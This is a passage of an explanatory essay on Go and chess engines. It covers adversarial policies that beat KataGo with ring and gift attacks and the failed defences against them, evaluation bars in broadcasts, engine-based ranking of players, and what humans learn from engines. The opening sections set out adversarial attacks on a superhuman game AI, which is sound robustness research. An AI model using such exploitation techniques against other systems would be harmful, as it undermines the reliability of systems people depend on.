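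Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-coded rule and trained a new adversary, which learned what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large, closed ring, while it surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. A novice who knows the trick can save the ring in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. In the sample games on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, most of the adversary's wins are by more than 100 points.

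The adversary used 600 playouts a move throughout. Its success depended on how much search KataGo had:

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 playouts per move. More search helps it against the adversary, but this was not a practical defence, because ten million playouts take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

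The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Elo ratings can't represent this circle. If KataGo is rated above the amateurs and the amateurs above the adversary, KataGo should beat the adversary nearly every time.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and another Go engine, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 playouts a move. Other players reproduced the attack against several more engines. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019,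 but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with a ring of stones under attack. By May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, won 94 per cent of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network. Using a slightly different ring, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 playouts.

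Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own remedy, which by then had been running for much longer. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The third was a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails for large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new Go engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players.

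All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The results in the table are from Tseng and colleagues, except the 27 per cent figure, which is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins, by the defender's playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
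| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a line of play that depends on taking one back. But the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

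The ring attacks against the nine-round defence look almost alike to a person. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of sample games, describes how the separately trained adversary builds its ring. The adversary first induces KataGo to make bamboo joints, which are normally efficient, well-connected shapes in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. In one game the first joint appears at move 24, and by move 102 the joints are part of a large ring. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it met in training, but a ring with a different shape or a different group inside still defeated it.

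The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary hardly ever won once KataGo had 4,096 playouts, and even the most successful new attacks did less well than the original had against an unprotected KataGo. Defending against one known attack also took little computing power compared with finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round contest. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work. Since the transformer failed as well, they suspect that the cause is self-play, because an engine that only plays copies of itself rarely sees a strategy that it would judge to be bad.

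In 2026 KataGo's developers released their own transformer network. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that in normal games it plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. But the transformer from 2024 also lost to the ring attack, so the new design alone is no reason to think KataGo is now safe from it.

### Unbeatable in play, fallible in judgement

For chess, the evidence supports the essay's claim. Stockfish beats every human in normal play, yet a beginner can prove it wrong about a fortress. This weakness has little effect on its results because fortresses are rare in games, and misjudging one usually loses half a point, when a supposed win turns out to be a draw. The essay concludes more broadly that an AI system could defeat humanity while remaining worse than people at some tasks. For Go, the claim that engines are unbeatable was too strong. People who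 try to play well can't beat them, but Pelrine won by playing in a way that would lose to an amateur.

Someone reviewing their own games needn't worry much about ring attacks, since an opponent has to build the ring on purpose. Engine mistakes in chess endgames with few pieces also matter little, because a player can look up the tablebase result. In Go, an engine's recommendation in a very close endgame deserves some doubt. Fortresses can mislead a chess player who studies blocked positions. The engine may show a large advantage for dozens of moves, and when its evaluation finally drops, an accuracy score may count a move that changed nothing as a mistake.

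The most common engine errors are small. In almost a fifth of the master positions, Leela's expected score changed by more than 2.5 points after its own recommended move. Some drift is normal, because the result becomes clearer as a game goes on. But if such drift lowered Lichess's Win% by 2.5 points, a perfect move would get an accuracy score of only about 89 per cent. Two moves whose evaluations differ by so little may be equally good.

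A user can catch some larger errors by playing out the engine's principal variation and checking whether the evaluation holds. This would have exposed Leela's losing rook move at once and, with some patience, the essay's fortress. It would have given little warning of the ring attack, because KataGo's evaluation often stayed high until the ring was one move from capture.

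## How did engine verdicts change the way games are watched and players are judged?

Most chess fans now see an engine's evaluation of a game while it is being played. Broadcasts show it as a number and as an evaluation bar, a black and white strip beside the board. The white part grows as the evaluation moves in White's favour. The players can't see the bar or consult an engine, so a beginner watching the broadcast may know that a grandmaster has made a mistake before either player does.

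### When strong players were the authority

Eckl compares the world championship broadcasts of 2000 and 2023 in *Engaging fans in “boring” sports*. In 2000 the screen showed one player's clock and nothing about the state of the match. Commentators described variations aloud, and viewers had to picture the positions. By 2023 the screen showed both clocks, the match score, the evaluation bar and a second board where commentators could play out their ideas.

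Without an evaluation bar, viewers relied on commentators to tell them who stood better. In *Chess Broadcasts on the Internet*, the chess historian Winter (2015) praised five hosts who explained both the obvious and the complex for hours, and who admitted when they didn't know something. He criticized viewers who followed the same games with an engine running and posted scornful, confident judgments of them. He thought the players' hesitant interviews after a game gave a truer picture of how hard chess is, even for the greatest masters.

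Go masters had even higher standing. Jiuheng He, a Go player who researches AI at Cornell University, says in *How AI turned the ancient sport of Go upside down* that the masters had seemed to "stand on mountains" and that all knowledge of the game flowed from them. Some published books of life advice. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, asks in his memoir what role a professional has in a game with a predetermined answer, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. KataGo only estimates that answer, but its estimates are so much better than a professional's that any error in them hardly matters to someone watching.

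Even grandmasters now check one another with computers. Winter considers Yasser Seirawan the best online commentator. In the Russian Chess Federation's interview *Yasser Seirawan*, Seirawan said that if he were watching at home, he would listen to his fellow grandmaster Peter Svidler reel off variations and confirm with a computer that Svidler was right.

### The argument over the evaluation bar

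The evaluation bar is most useful to people who can't judge a position themselves. Eckl shows two positions from his win against an International Master (the title below grandmaster) and admits that many readers won't understand what changed between them. With the bar added, those readers can at least tell when to get excited if they support Black.

Go viewers may gain even more, because a game can be close to its end before an amateur can tell who is ahead. Kwon reports that AI now makes it clear to fans during matches who is leading. In *Why humans fail against AI*, a Go forum thread, Elom thought that some Korean league broadcasts already showed estimates of who was ahead beside the professional commentary, and that even beginners could now follow their favourite player's games. Bill Spight, another user in the thread, compared a bot's published win rates to a scoreboard. In *Go Lives*,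 the Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz that he finds KataGo's score lead more useful to people than a win rate, because Go players judge a game by counting points.

In chess, the bar became a public controversy in April 2024, during the Candidates tournament, which decides who will challenge the world champion. Next Level Chess (2024), a grandmaster's blog, argued that broadcasts meant to attract new viewers should have the bar, because newcomers need a quick score when they tune in. It quoted Jon Ludvig Hammer, a grandmaster and experienced commentator, who accepted engine-free broadcasts for a niche audience but wanted the big ones always to use an engine. The niche example was ChessDojo, a channel where grandmasters comment without an engine.

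The blog also describes a commentator who suggests a capture, puts it on the board, sees that "the engine hates it" and takes it back. Viewers learn that the capture is bad, but not why a grandmaster found it attractive or what refutes it. The blogger suggests showing the bar only for the actual game position, not for variations the commentators try out. Broadcasters could also give the engine to one commentator and let the others work without it.

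Say Chess' *The Great Eval Bar Debate* puts more of the blame on presentation. Chess.com had merged with its rival Chess24, whose older broadcasts let grandmasters such as Svidler and Jan Gustafsson analyse at the slow pace of the games. Say Chess found Chess.com's style closer to American sports coverage, with announcers building drama from statistics, facial expressions and swings of the bar. On this view, removing the bar would change little if the announcers still hurried from one game to the next.

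These are the opinions of people who watch and present a lot of chess, and none of them measured what viewers enjoyed or learned. Eckl credits better broadcasting with part of the game's recent growth, but the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in players during the same years. Next Level Chess recommends that viewers who want to improve think about a position without help, write down their thoughts, compare them with the commentator's and only then check them with an engine.

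Broadcasts could also show the chances of each result instead of the engine's evaluation. Eckl says that a game with an evaluation below 1.0 is mostly still drawable and that a side with 2.0 or more almost always wins. This is true of engines, but grandmasters had an expected score of only about 82 per cent at +2. Cohen, in *Automated Chess Commentary's Sorry State And Possible Improvements*, proposes a network trained on human games that would take the position, both players' ratings, the time control and the time left, and give the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. He would train it to minimise the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chances and the actual results. If a forecast gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning, the squared error for that outcome is 0.09 when White wins and 0.49 when White doesn't. Cohen expects such a network to be too weak for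 top grandmaster games unless it also receives Stockfish's evaluation. Hamood's model of elite games combines the two kinds of information in much this way.

### The best move and the move a person can find

A bar based on human results would still not show why a position is hard. In the fifth round of the 2019 World Cup, Alexander Grischuk made a queen move against Ding Liren, and engines showed −2.91, an advantage for Ding, as Black, worth almost an extra piece. Ding thought for nearly seven minutes and chose a reply that left the game about level, and it ended in a draw. Viewers with engines jeered at Grischuk for blundering and at Ding for missing the win.

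Shah (2019), in *Have the engines led us to lose our respect for the elite GMs*, works through the win that Ding missed. Black has to offer a bishop for a rook, bring the queen to f5 and then to c2, and later sacrifice a knight on h2. After White's king takes the knight, only a rook move to h6 wins, since capturing a white knight in return lets White force a draw. Black would have to see that rook move seven moves earlier, before starting the line, and without knowing that there was a win to look for, while viewers with an engine could see both that a win existed and how to play it.

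Shah, an International Master, had been caught out in the same way. At a tournament in Qatar in 2015, he told the grandmaster Pentala Harikrishna over breakfast that Harikrishna had been lucky the day before, because his opponent had missed a strong bishop move. Harikrishna asked what would have happened if he had castled in reply. Castling wasn't among the engine's first three choices, so Shah hadn't looked at it, and he couldn't find an answer at the table. He later worked out that White does get a clear advantage, but only by giving up a pawn. The engine had been right about the bishop move, and Shah had repeated its verdict without knowing the reasons.

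Players meet the same problem when they leave the moves they prepared at home. *Objectively worse but practically better* (2021) describes how a player can follow computer-approved moves into a position that the engine rates as fine but that is very hard to play. According to the post, a large difference of this kind is unusual between grandmasters. The post also cites the chess streamer Simon Williams, who advises ordinary players to aim for positions they understand, even when the engine rates others higher.

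### Measuring how hard a line is

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to put a number on this difficulty. He starts from the gap between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves. If the gap is Δ centipawns, he assumes that a player finds the best move with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ measures how coarse the player's judgement is. Barthelemy sets it at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. The entropy of a variation is then the sum of −log₂ p over its moves, counting the moves of both sides. A move that the player is certain to find adds nothing, and a coin toss between two moves adds one bit.

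In a principal variation of eight half-moves, the length he uses, the best move might be ahead by 10 centipawns at four of them and by 300 at the other four.

| | Beginner (Δ₀ = 100) | Expert (Δ₀ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the best move, gap of 10 | 52% | 73% |
| Chance of finding the best move, gap of 300 | 95% | almost 100% |
| Entropy of the whole variation | 4.0 bits | 1.8 bits |
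| Chance of finding all eight moves | 6% | 29% |

Barthelemy treats four bits, or sixteen equally likely paths, as roughly the limit of what people can manage. He applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners, the average entropy stayed between six and seven bits throughout the game. For experts, it started at around four, soon fell, and rose again in long endgames. The experts' difficult variations were concentrated in positions the engine rated nearly equal, and 64 per cent of all positions were within 100 centipawns of equality. He concludes that evaluations are often of little practical use to players below expert level.

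No beginners or experts took part, however. The three levels are three values of Δ₀ in a formula, which Barthelemy chose after looking at earlier research, so the study shows what would follow if people chose moves as the formula assumes. The formula can also misjudge how hard a choice is. When two moves are almost equally good, it counts the choice as hard, although a player who picks the second-best loses next to nothing. When one move is far better than the rest, it counts that move as easy to find. In the line that Ding avoided, the rook move wins and capturing the knight draws. If that capture is Black's second-best move, the gap is around 300 centipawns, and the formula gives a beginner a 95 per cent chance of finding the rook move, which Ding may well have missed. Variation entropy measures how sharply the engine distinguishes between moves, and a person can struggle to see a move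 that the engine rates far above the rest.

### Predicting what people will play

The alternative is to learn from the moves that people choose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program that uses the same kind of network as Leela but is trained to predict the next human move instead of the best one. There are nine versions, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in its band. Maia also receives the last six moves by each player, and it doesn't search. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because people don't calculate the way a search does.

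For the test, the researchers took 10,000 other games from each band. They left out the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. That left roughly 500,000 positions per band. The table shows how often each program picked the move the human played, in the band where it did best.

| Program | Correct predictions | Players it predicted best |
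|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 5 half-moves | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 half-moves | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, partly trained | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |

An engine can play at an amateur's level and still make quite different mistakes. Websites commonly weaken engines for human opponents by limiting their search, but Stockfish searching 15 half-moves ahead predicted even low-rated players' moves better than Stockfish searching five. The partly trained Leela matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

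Maia also predicted large human errors better than Leela did. Its accuracy was just over half, but no program could get close to 100 per cent, because two people of equal rating often play different moves in the same position. The versions for 1100 and 1900 picked the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so most single moves reveal little about a player's strength. A successor, Maia-2, described by Tang, Jiao and colleagues in 2024, replaces the separate versions with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input.

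Maia's network gives a probability for every legal move, so a broadcast could show how likely a player of a given rating is to find the winning one. This would be less reliable for Ding's position, because Maia's training stopped at a rating of 1900 and its advantage over ordinary engines shrinks with stronger players. A separate network in the same study estimates whether a person is about to blunder, that is, make a move that lowers their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It clearly beat simpler methods, and such a warning would give viewers more information about a tense position than an evaluation of 0.0.

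### Ranking the champions of the past

Engines also changed how people judge players who never met. Elo ratings can't settle whether José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, played better than Garry Kasparov, because the formula needs games that link their generations. In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko compared champions using an engine. They used a modified version of Crafty, searching 12 half-moves deep, to analyze the world championship games of every champion from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. They skipped the opening moves and positions in which one side was already clearly winning. For every remaining move, they recorded how much worse Crafty rated it than the engine's first choice, then averaged these differences for each champion.

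Capablanca ranked first, with the smallest average loss, and Steinitz ranked last. A player who avoids complications has fewer chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also estimated how difficult each position was. They ran Crafty to increasing depths and recorded how often its top-ranked move changed, and by how much. A position counted as simple if the top-ranked move stayed the same at every depth. By this measure Capablanca had faced easy positions, which fits his reputation for clear, simple play.

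Many readers objected that Crafty, rated at around 2620, was weaker than the champions it was judging. When Kasparov's move differed from Crafty's choice, Kasparov's was probably better, but the method would still have counted it as an error. Some suspected that the method would favour players close to Crafty's strength.

A fallible judge can nevertheless rank players correctly. Suppose that every position offers one good move and one bad one, that the judge recognises the good move with probability *p*, and that a player chooses it with probability *q*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

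pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A judge that is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with a player who is right 90 per cent of the time in 66 per cent of positions, and with one who is right 80 per cent of the time in 62 per cent. It still ranks the two players correctly, even though both are better than it is. But the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4, so the judge needs many more positions to tell them apart.

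Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez tested the objection in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* (2008). They weakened Crafty by limiting it to shallower searches, because a perfect judge was hard to find. The players' scores changed with search depth, but players whose scores were far apart mostly kept their order. The researchers concluded that a stronger engine was unlikely to reverse those rankings. The study doesn't support a firm order for champions with nearly equal scores.

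The test doesn't fully remove the worry about style. The calculation above assumes that judge and player err independently, and Crafty uses the same evaluation rules at every depth. If those rules undervalue long-term attacks, an attacking champion will score too low however deep the search. The ranking also compares moves rather than talent, and later champions could study earlier champions' games.

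### Human errors against exact answers

A tablebase records the result of perfect play, so there is no question of whether it is strong enough to judge a move. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan took positions with at most six pieces from millions of recorded games, most of them played online. They counted a move as a blunder if it changed the result under perfect play, for example from a win to a draw.

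The study compared three possible explanations for blunders: the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position. It measured difficulty as the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, this share is 75 per cent, which is also how often a player moving at random would blunder.

A position's difficulty predicted blunders far better than the player's rating or remaining time. On a set with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, predictions from difficulty alone were right almost three times out of four, while predictions from ratings alone were little better than guessing. Stronger players blundered less often on average, as did players who had more than a few seconds left, but the difficulty of the position usually mattered more than the strength of the player. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker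 ones, apparently because they followed a sound general principle that led to the wrong move.

This result covers endings with few pieces, which may not be typical of the whole game. It is still a reason to distrust any grade that ignores difficulty, such as an accuracy score. Another such grade appeared in a Go program that Kwon saw at a children's school in Hong Kong, which gave the percentage by which a player's moves matched the AI's. The program also marked good moves in green and bad ones in red.

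### Grading the moves and comments of language models

Researchers now also use engines to grade large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Unlike a chess engine, a language model writes its move as text and may name an illegal one. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues therefore first tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random, and recorded illegal moves and unfinished games as well as results and move quality. Many models failed to win consistently even against this opponent. The researchers then had the best ones play an engine with adjustable strength, and put OpenAI's o3 at an Elo rating of about 750, a little above a beginner. Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, so this figure does not describe current ones.

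This kind of rating covers only moves, and a model can recommend the right move for a false reason. In the position from the first section, where a white knight can fork a rook and a bishop, a model might choose the fork but explain that it attacks the queen. An engine would give the move full marks, even though the wrong explanation would mislead a student. Sometimes a comment correctly describes a real threat but recommends a move that loses to a stronger one.

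Each kind of claim in a comment needs a different check. A short program can test whether a knight attacks the queen, because that follows from the rules. An engine can test whether a fork wins a piece by searching every reply. If a comment calls the fork the only good move, the checker can compare its evaluation with that of the second-best move. But the claim "White plays for control of the centre" cannot be tested this way. An engine may confirm that the move is best and that White's pieces control the centre, yet the move may be best for another reason.

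In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2025), Kim, Goh and colleagues tried to improve both the writing and the checking of chess comments. They extracted the concepts that mattered most in a position, such as king safety or a threat, from a strong chess network and gave them to a language model along with the engine's analysis. Human judges found the resulting comments accurate and fluent. A second language model, also given the engine's analysis, graded comments automatically. It can catch a comment that contradicts the engine, but it has to interpret the comment's words itself, and it can get this wrong if it misunderstands the chess.

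Nam Chi-hyung, a professor who has taught Go for more than 20 years, told Kwon that AI can pick the right moves but can't explain why, and that people still need her to interpret them. Morse thinks Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, calculated at least as well as KataGo in their 2026 match. He attributes Shin's difficulty to judgement, because Shin could read out two quite different lines, one winning by perhaps nine points and the other by seven, without being able to tell which was better. KataGo can estimate the score in both positions, but its estimates come from a network that combines information from the whole board, and there may be no short sequence of moves that a teacher could show a student to justify the difference.

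## What have players learned from engines, and can they still add anything to them?

A player can memorise an engine's move and use it without understanding why it works. Chess professionals do this mostly in the opening, and often start a game knowing fifteen or twenty moves of a line by heart. Go professionals depend on engines just as much. Shin Jinseo told Kwon that he spends more than 70 per cent of his training hours with KataGo.

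### Preparing an opening

A player preparing for one opponent usually starts with a database of that person's games, looking for openings the opponent has handled badly or for a way around the ones the opponent knows best. In the final of the 2025 World Cup, Javokhir Sindarov met Wei Yi, who relied on the Petroff Defence. Black can only play the Petroff if White begins by advancing the king's pawn. In the tiebreak, Sindarov advanced his queen's pawn instead (FIDE, 2025). He won the tiebreak 1½ to ½, which won him the cup.

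The player then analyzes the chosen opening with an engine, which can list its best three or five moves with an evaluation for each. The player enters one, goes through the opponent's sensible replies, lets the engine search again after each reply, and saves the results in a file. Top players pay other grandmasters, known as seconds, to do much of this work.

The engine's first choice is not always the best move to play, because the opponent has the same engine and has probably studied that move. For example, White's top move might be evaluated at +0.30 and leave Black several good replies. A rarer move might be evaluated at only +0.10, but with just one reply that holds White to that, while any other reply gives White +1.20. The formula for grandmasters in the second section converts these evaluations to expected scores of about 56, 52 and 71 per cent. The rarer move is therefore better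 if Black has less than about an 80 per cent chance of finding the right reply. If Black has prepared that reply at home, choosing the rarer move lowers White's expected score by almost 4 percentage points.

Finally, the player has to memorise the file. If Black has three reasonable replies at each of eight turns, there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, lines to know. Many of them lead to the same positions, but an engine can still analyse far more than a person can remember. Players learn the lines they expect to meet, rehearse them shortly before the game, and study typical plans for the rest.

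A player who is behind in a match may choose an opening that engines rate lower. Gukesh Dommaraju, the world champion, was two points behind Sindarov going into the ninth game of their 2026 title match. As Black, he played the Modern Defence, which lets White occupy the centre with pawns and attacks them later. According to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026), he wanted winning chances, and the game was the most error-ridden of the match up to that point. Sindarov missed several opportunities to win, and the game was drawn after 41 moves. Players rarely publish their engine analysis, so outsiders can usually see only which opening they chose.

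### An opening that Go players had to relearn

In Go, engines overturned some advice that teachers had given for generations. Black often starts by placing a stone on a corner's 4–4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges. White can invade the corner at the 3–3 point, diagonally behind that stone. The invading stones nearly always survive with a small territory, but Black gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to warn against invading in the first few moves because they thought the wall was worth more than the corner.

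Around New Year 2017, a new version of AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all. In several, it invaded at the 3–3 point very early. It also left out two moves that ended the textbook sequence and strengthened Black's wall. Within about a year, the early invasion was common in professional games. The usual explanation is that White's corner is certain, while a wall is of little use on a nearly empty board.

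The change went well beyond one opening. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares moves from 300 years of human games with the choices of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero. The share of human moves that matched the engine's choice had long been growing, and it rose steeply from 2017, when such an engine became publicly available.

Professional Go players improved after superhuman engines appeared, although matching an engine more often doesn't necessarily mean playing better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used an engine to simulate 58 billion continuations and estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning compared with the engine's own choice. Move quality rose significantly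 after superhuman engines appeared. Players also made more novel moves, meaning moves not found in earlier games, and these became more strongly associated with good play.

*Computers and chess masters* cites a separate study by Choi and colleagues that measured how much Go players improved after a free engine came out in early 2017. Move quality had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above the old level in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

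These studies use engines to grade players who have learned from engines, so a professional who copies an engine's mistake gets a good score for it. This probably affects the results only slightly, because engines judge ordinary openings so much better than professionals do. It is harder to show that engines caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a useful comparison by Shin and colleagues, in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so engines may not account for the whole difference.

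### The first chess computers

Home chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had practically no access to them until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap to study over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. They compared how the ratings of Western and Soviet players changed over time. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as better chess books.

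Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points. By the Elo formula, that gives an expected score of 51.6 per cent against a previously equal player without access. The estimate covers everyone in a region, including players who never used a chess computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more. Western players pulled ahead only after 1977, and Soviet players caught up after 1989.

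Other results suggest that the benefit came from the computers, although the end of the Cold War also changed much else for Soviet players, including their freedom to travel to tournaments. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale that year benefited, and the benefit was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where training partners were harder to find. Early machines varied their play little when they had White, so people mostly practised with White against them. Western players' moves also improved more with White than with Black, although this difference could be due to chance.

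Training against machines also had a drawback. Players with access to chess computers were less likely to turn an opponent's serious mistake into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest this is because machines don't get tired or careless, so people who train with them get less practice at punishing human blunders. They propose training programs that sometimes make such mistakes on purpose.

### Who learns from an engine's feedback?

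Players now mostly use engines to review games they have already played. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) examined 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against computer opponents on Lichess. The site records whether anyone has requested an engine analysis of a game, but not who did. They chose games against computers because any request almost certainly came from the human player.

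People analysed 15 per cent of these games, including 21 per cent of their wins but only 11 per cent of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. Each analysed loss was associated with an increase of 0.05 percentage points in later accuracy scores, and each analysed win with a decrease of the same size. Accuracy scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so a player would not notice the improvement associated with even ten analysed losses.

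Even that improvement may not come from the feedback. Keen players analyse more games, but they also solve more puzzles and think harder. Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of keenness. They used variables that should affect the use of analysis without directly affecting skill, such as whether a player had discovered the analysis feature yet and how many games other people analysed that day. After this correction, the average effect of feedback was zero.

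The correction is open to doubt, because keen players may also discover the feature sooner. The study also follows each person for at most 50 games against computers, and those who reached 50 took an average of 53 days. It gives good reason to distrust simple comparisons between people who use engine analysis and those who don't, but it can't rule out that years of careful analysis help.

Riedl and Bogert conclude that engine feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Before they corrected for motivation, the stronger half gained 0.037 points of accuracy for each analysed game and the weaker half 0.021. But if motivation explains the gains, the gap might have widened just as much without engines, and the researchers leave that question open. Gaessler and Piezunka, by contrast, found that weaker players benefited most. The players they studied gained a practice opponent that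 many had lacked, while the Lichess users in Riedl and Bogert's study had many ways to train and had to decide for themselves to study their losses.

Riedl and Bogert also asked whether engines make openings more uniform. They calculated a daily index that is higher when games are spread more evenly across openings, and compared it before and after 42 updates to Lichess. In the 15 days after the 24 updates whose release notes mentioned "analysis", the index was 0.14 standard deviations lower. After the other 18 updates, it was 0.19 higher. The drop is barely statistically significant, and a release note may mention analysis only because of a minor fix. But they also found that players who had analysed more games were more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently.

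This can be compatible with the rise in novel moves in Go, because Shin and colleagues compared moves with those of the past, while Riedl and Bogert compared games played on the same day. If thousands of players adopt the same new opening from the same engine, their play becomes both more novel and more alike.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players usually learn from engines by looking at the moves and guessing the ideas behind them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's neural network itself. The network represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights for these numbers, so that the weighted sum is higher when the concept is present.

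To find such weights, they compared a line that AlphaZero's search preferred with an inferior line from the same search. The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose that at one step the preferred line gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the inferior line gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give sums of 0.9 and 0.3, so they separate the two lines at this step. The program looked for weights that did this at every step, favouring solutions with mostly zero weights.

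This produced many candidates, most of them useless. To find the teachable ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions showing a concept and tested it on other positions with the same concept. The weaker version had to be one that rarely chose the right moves before this training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games described each remaining concept better than patterns in human games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

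Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
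| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows why these ideas were hard. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

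The grandmasters did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If the concepts are treated as separate results, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. There was also no control group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. They call the result a proof of concept. The test didn't measure whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

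### Advanced chess and the freestyle tournament

People can also work with an engine during a game. Kasparov promoted this as "advanced chess". In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a computer at the board. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

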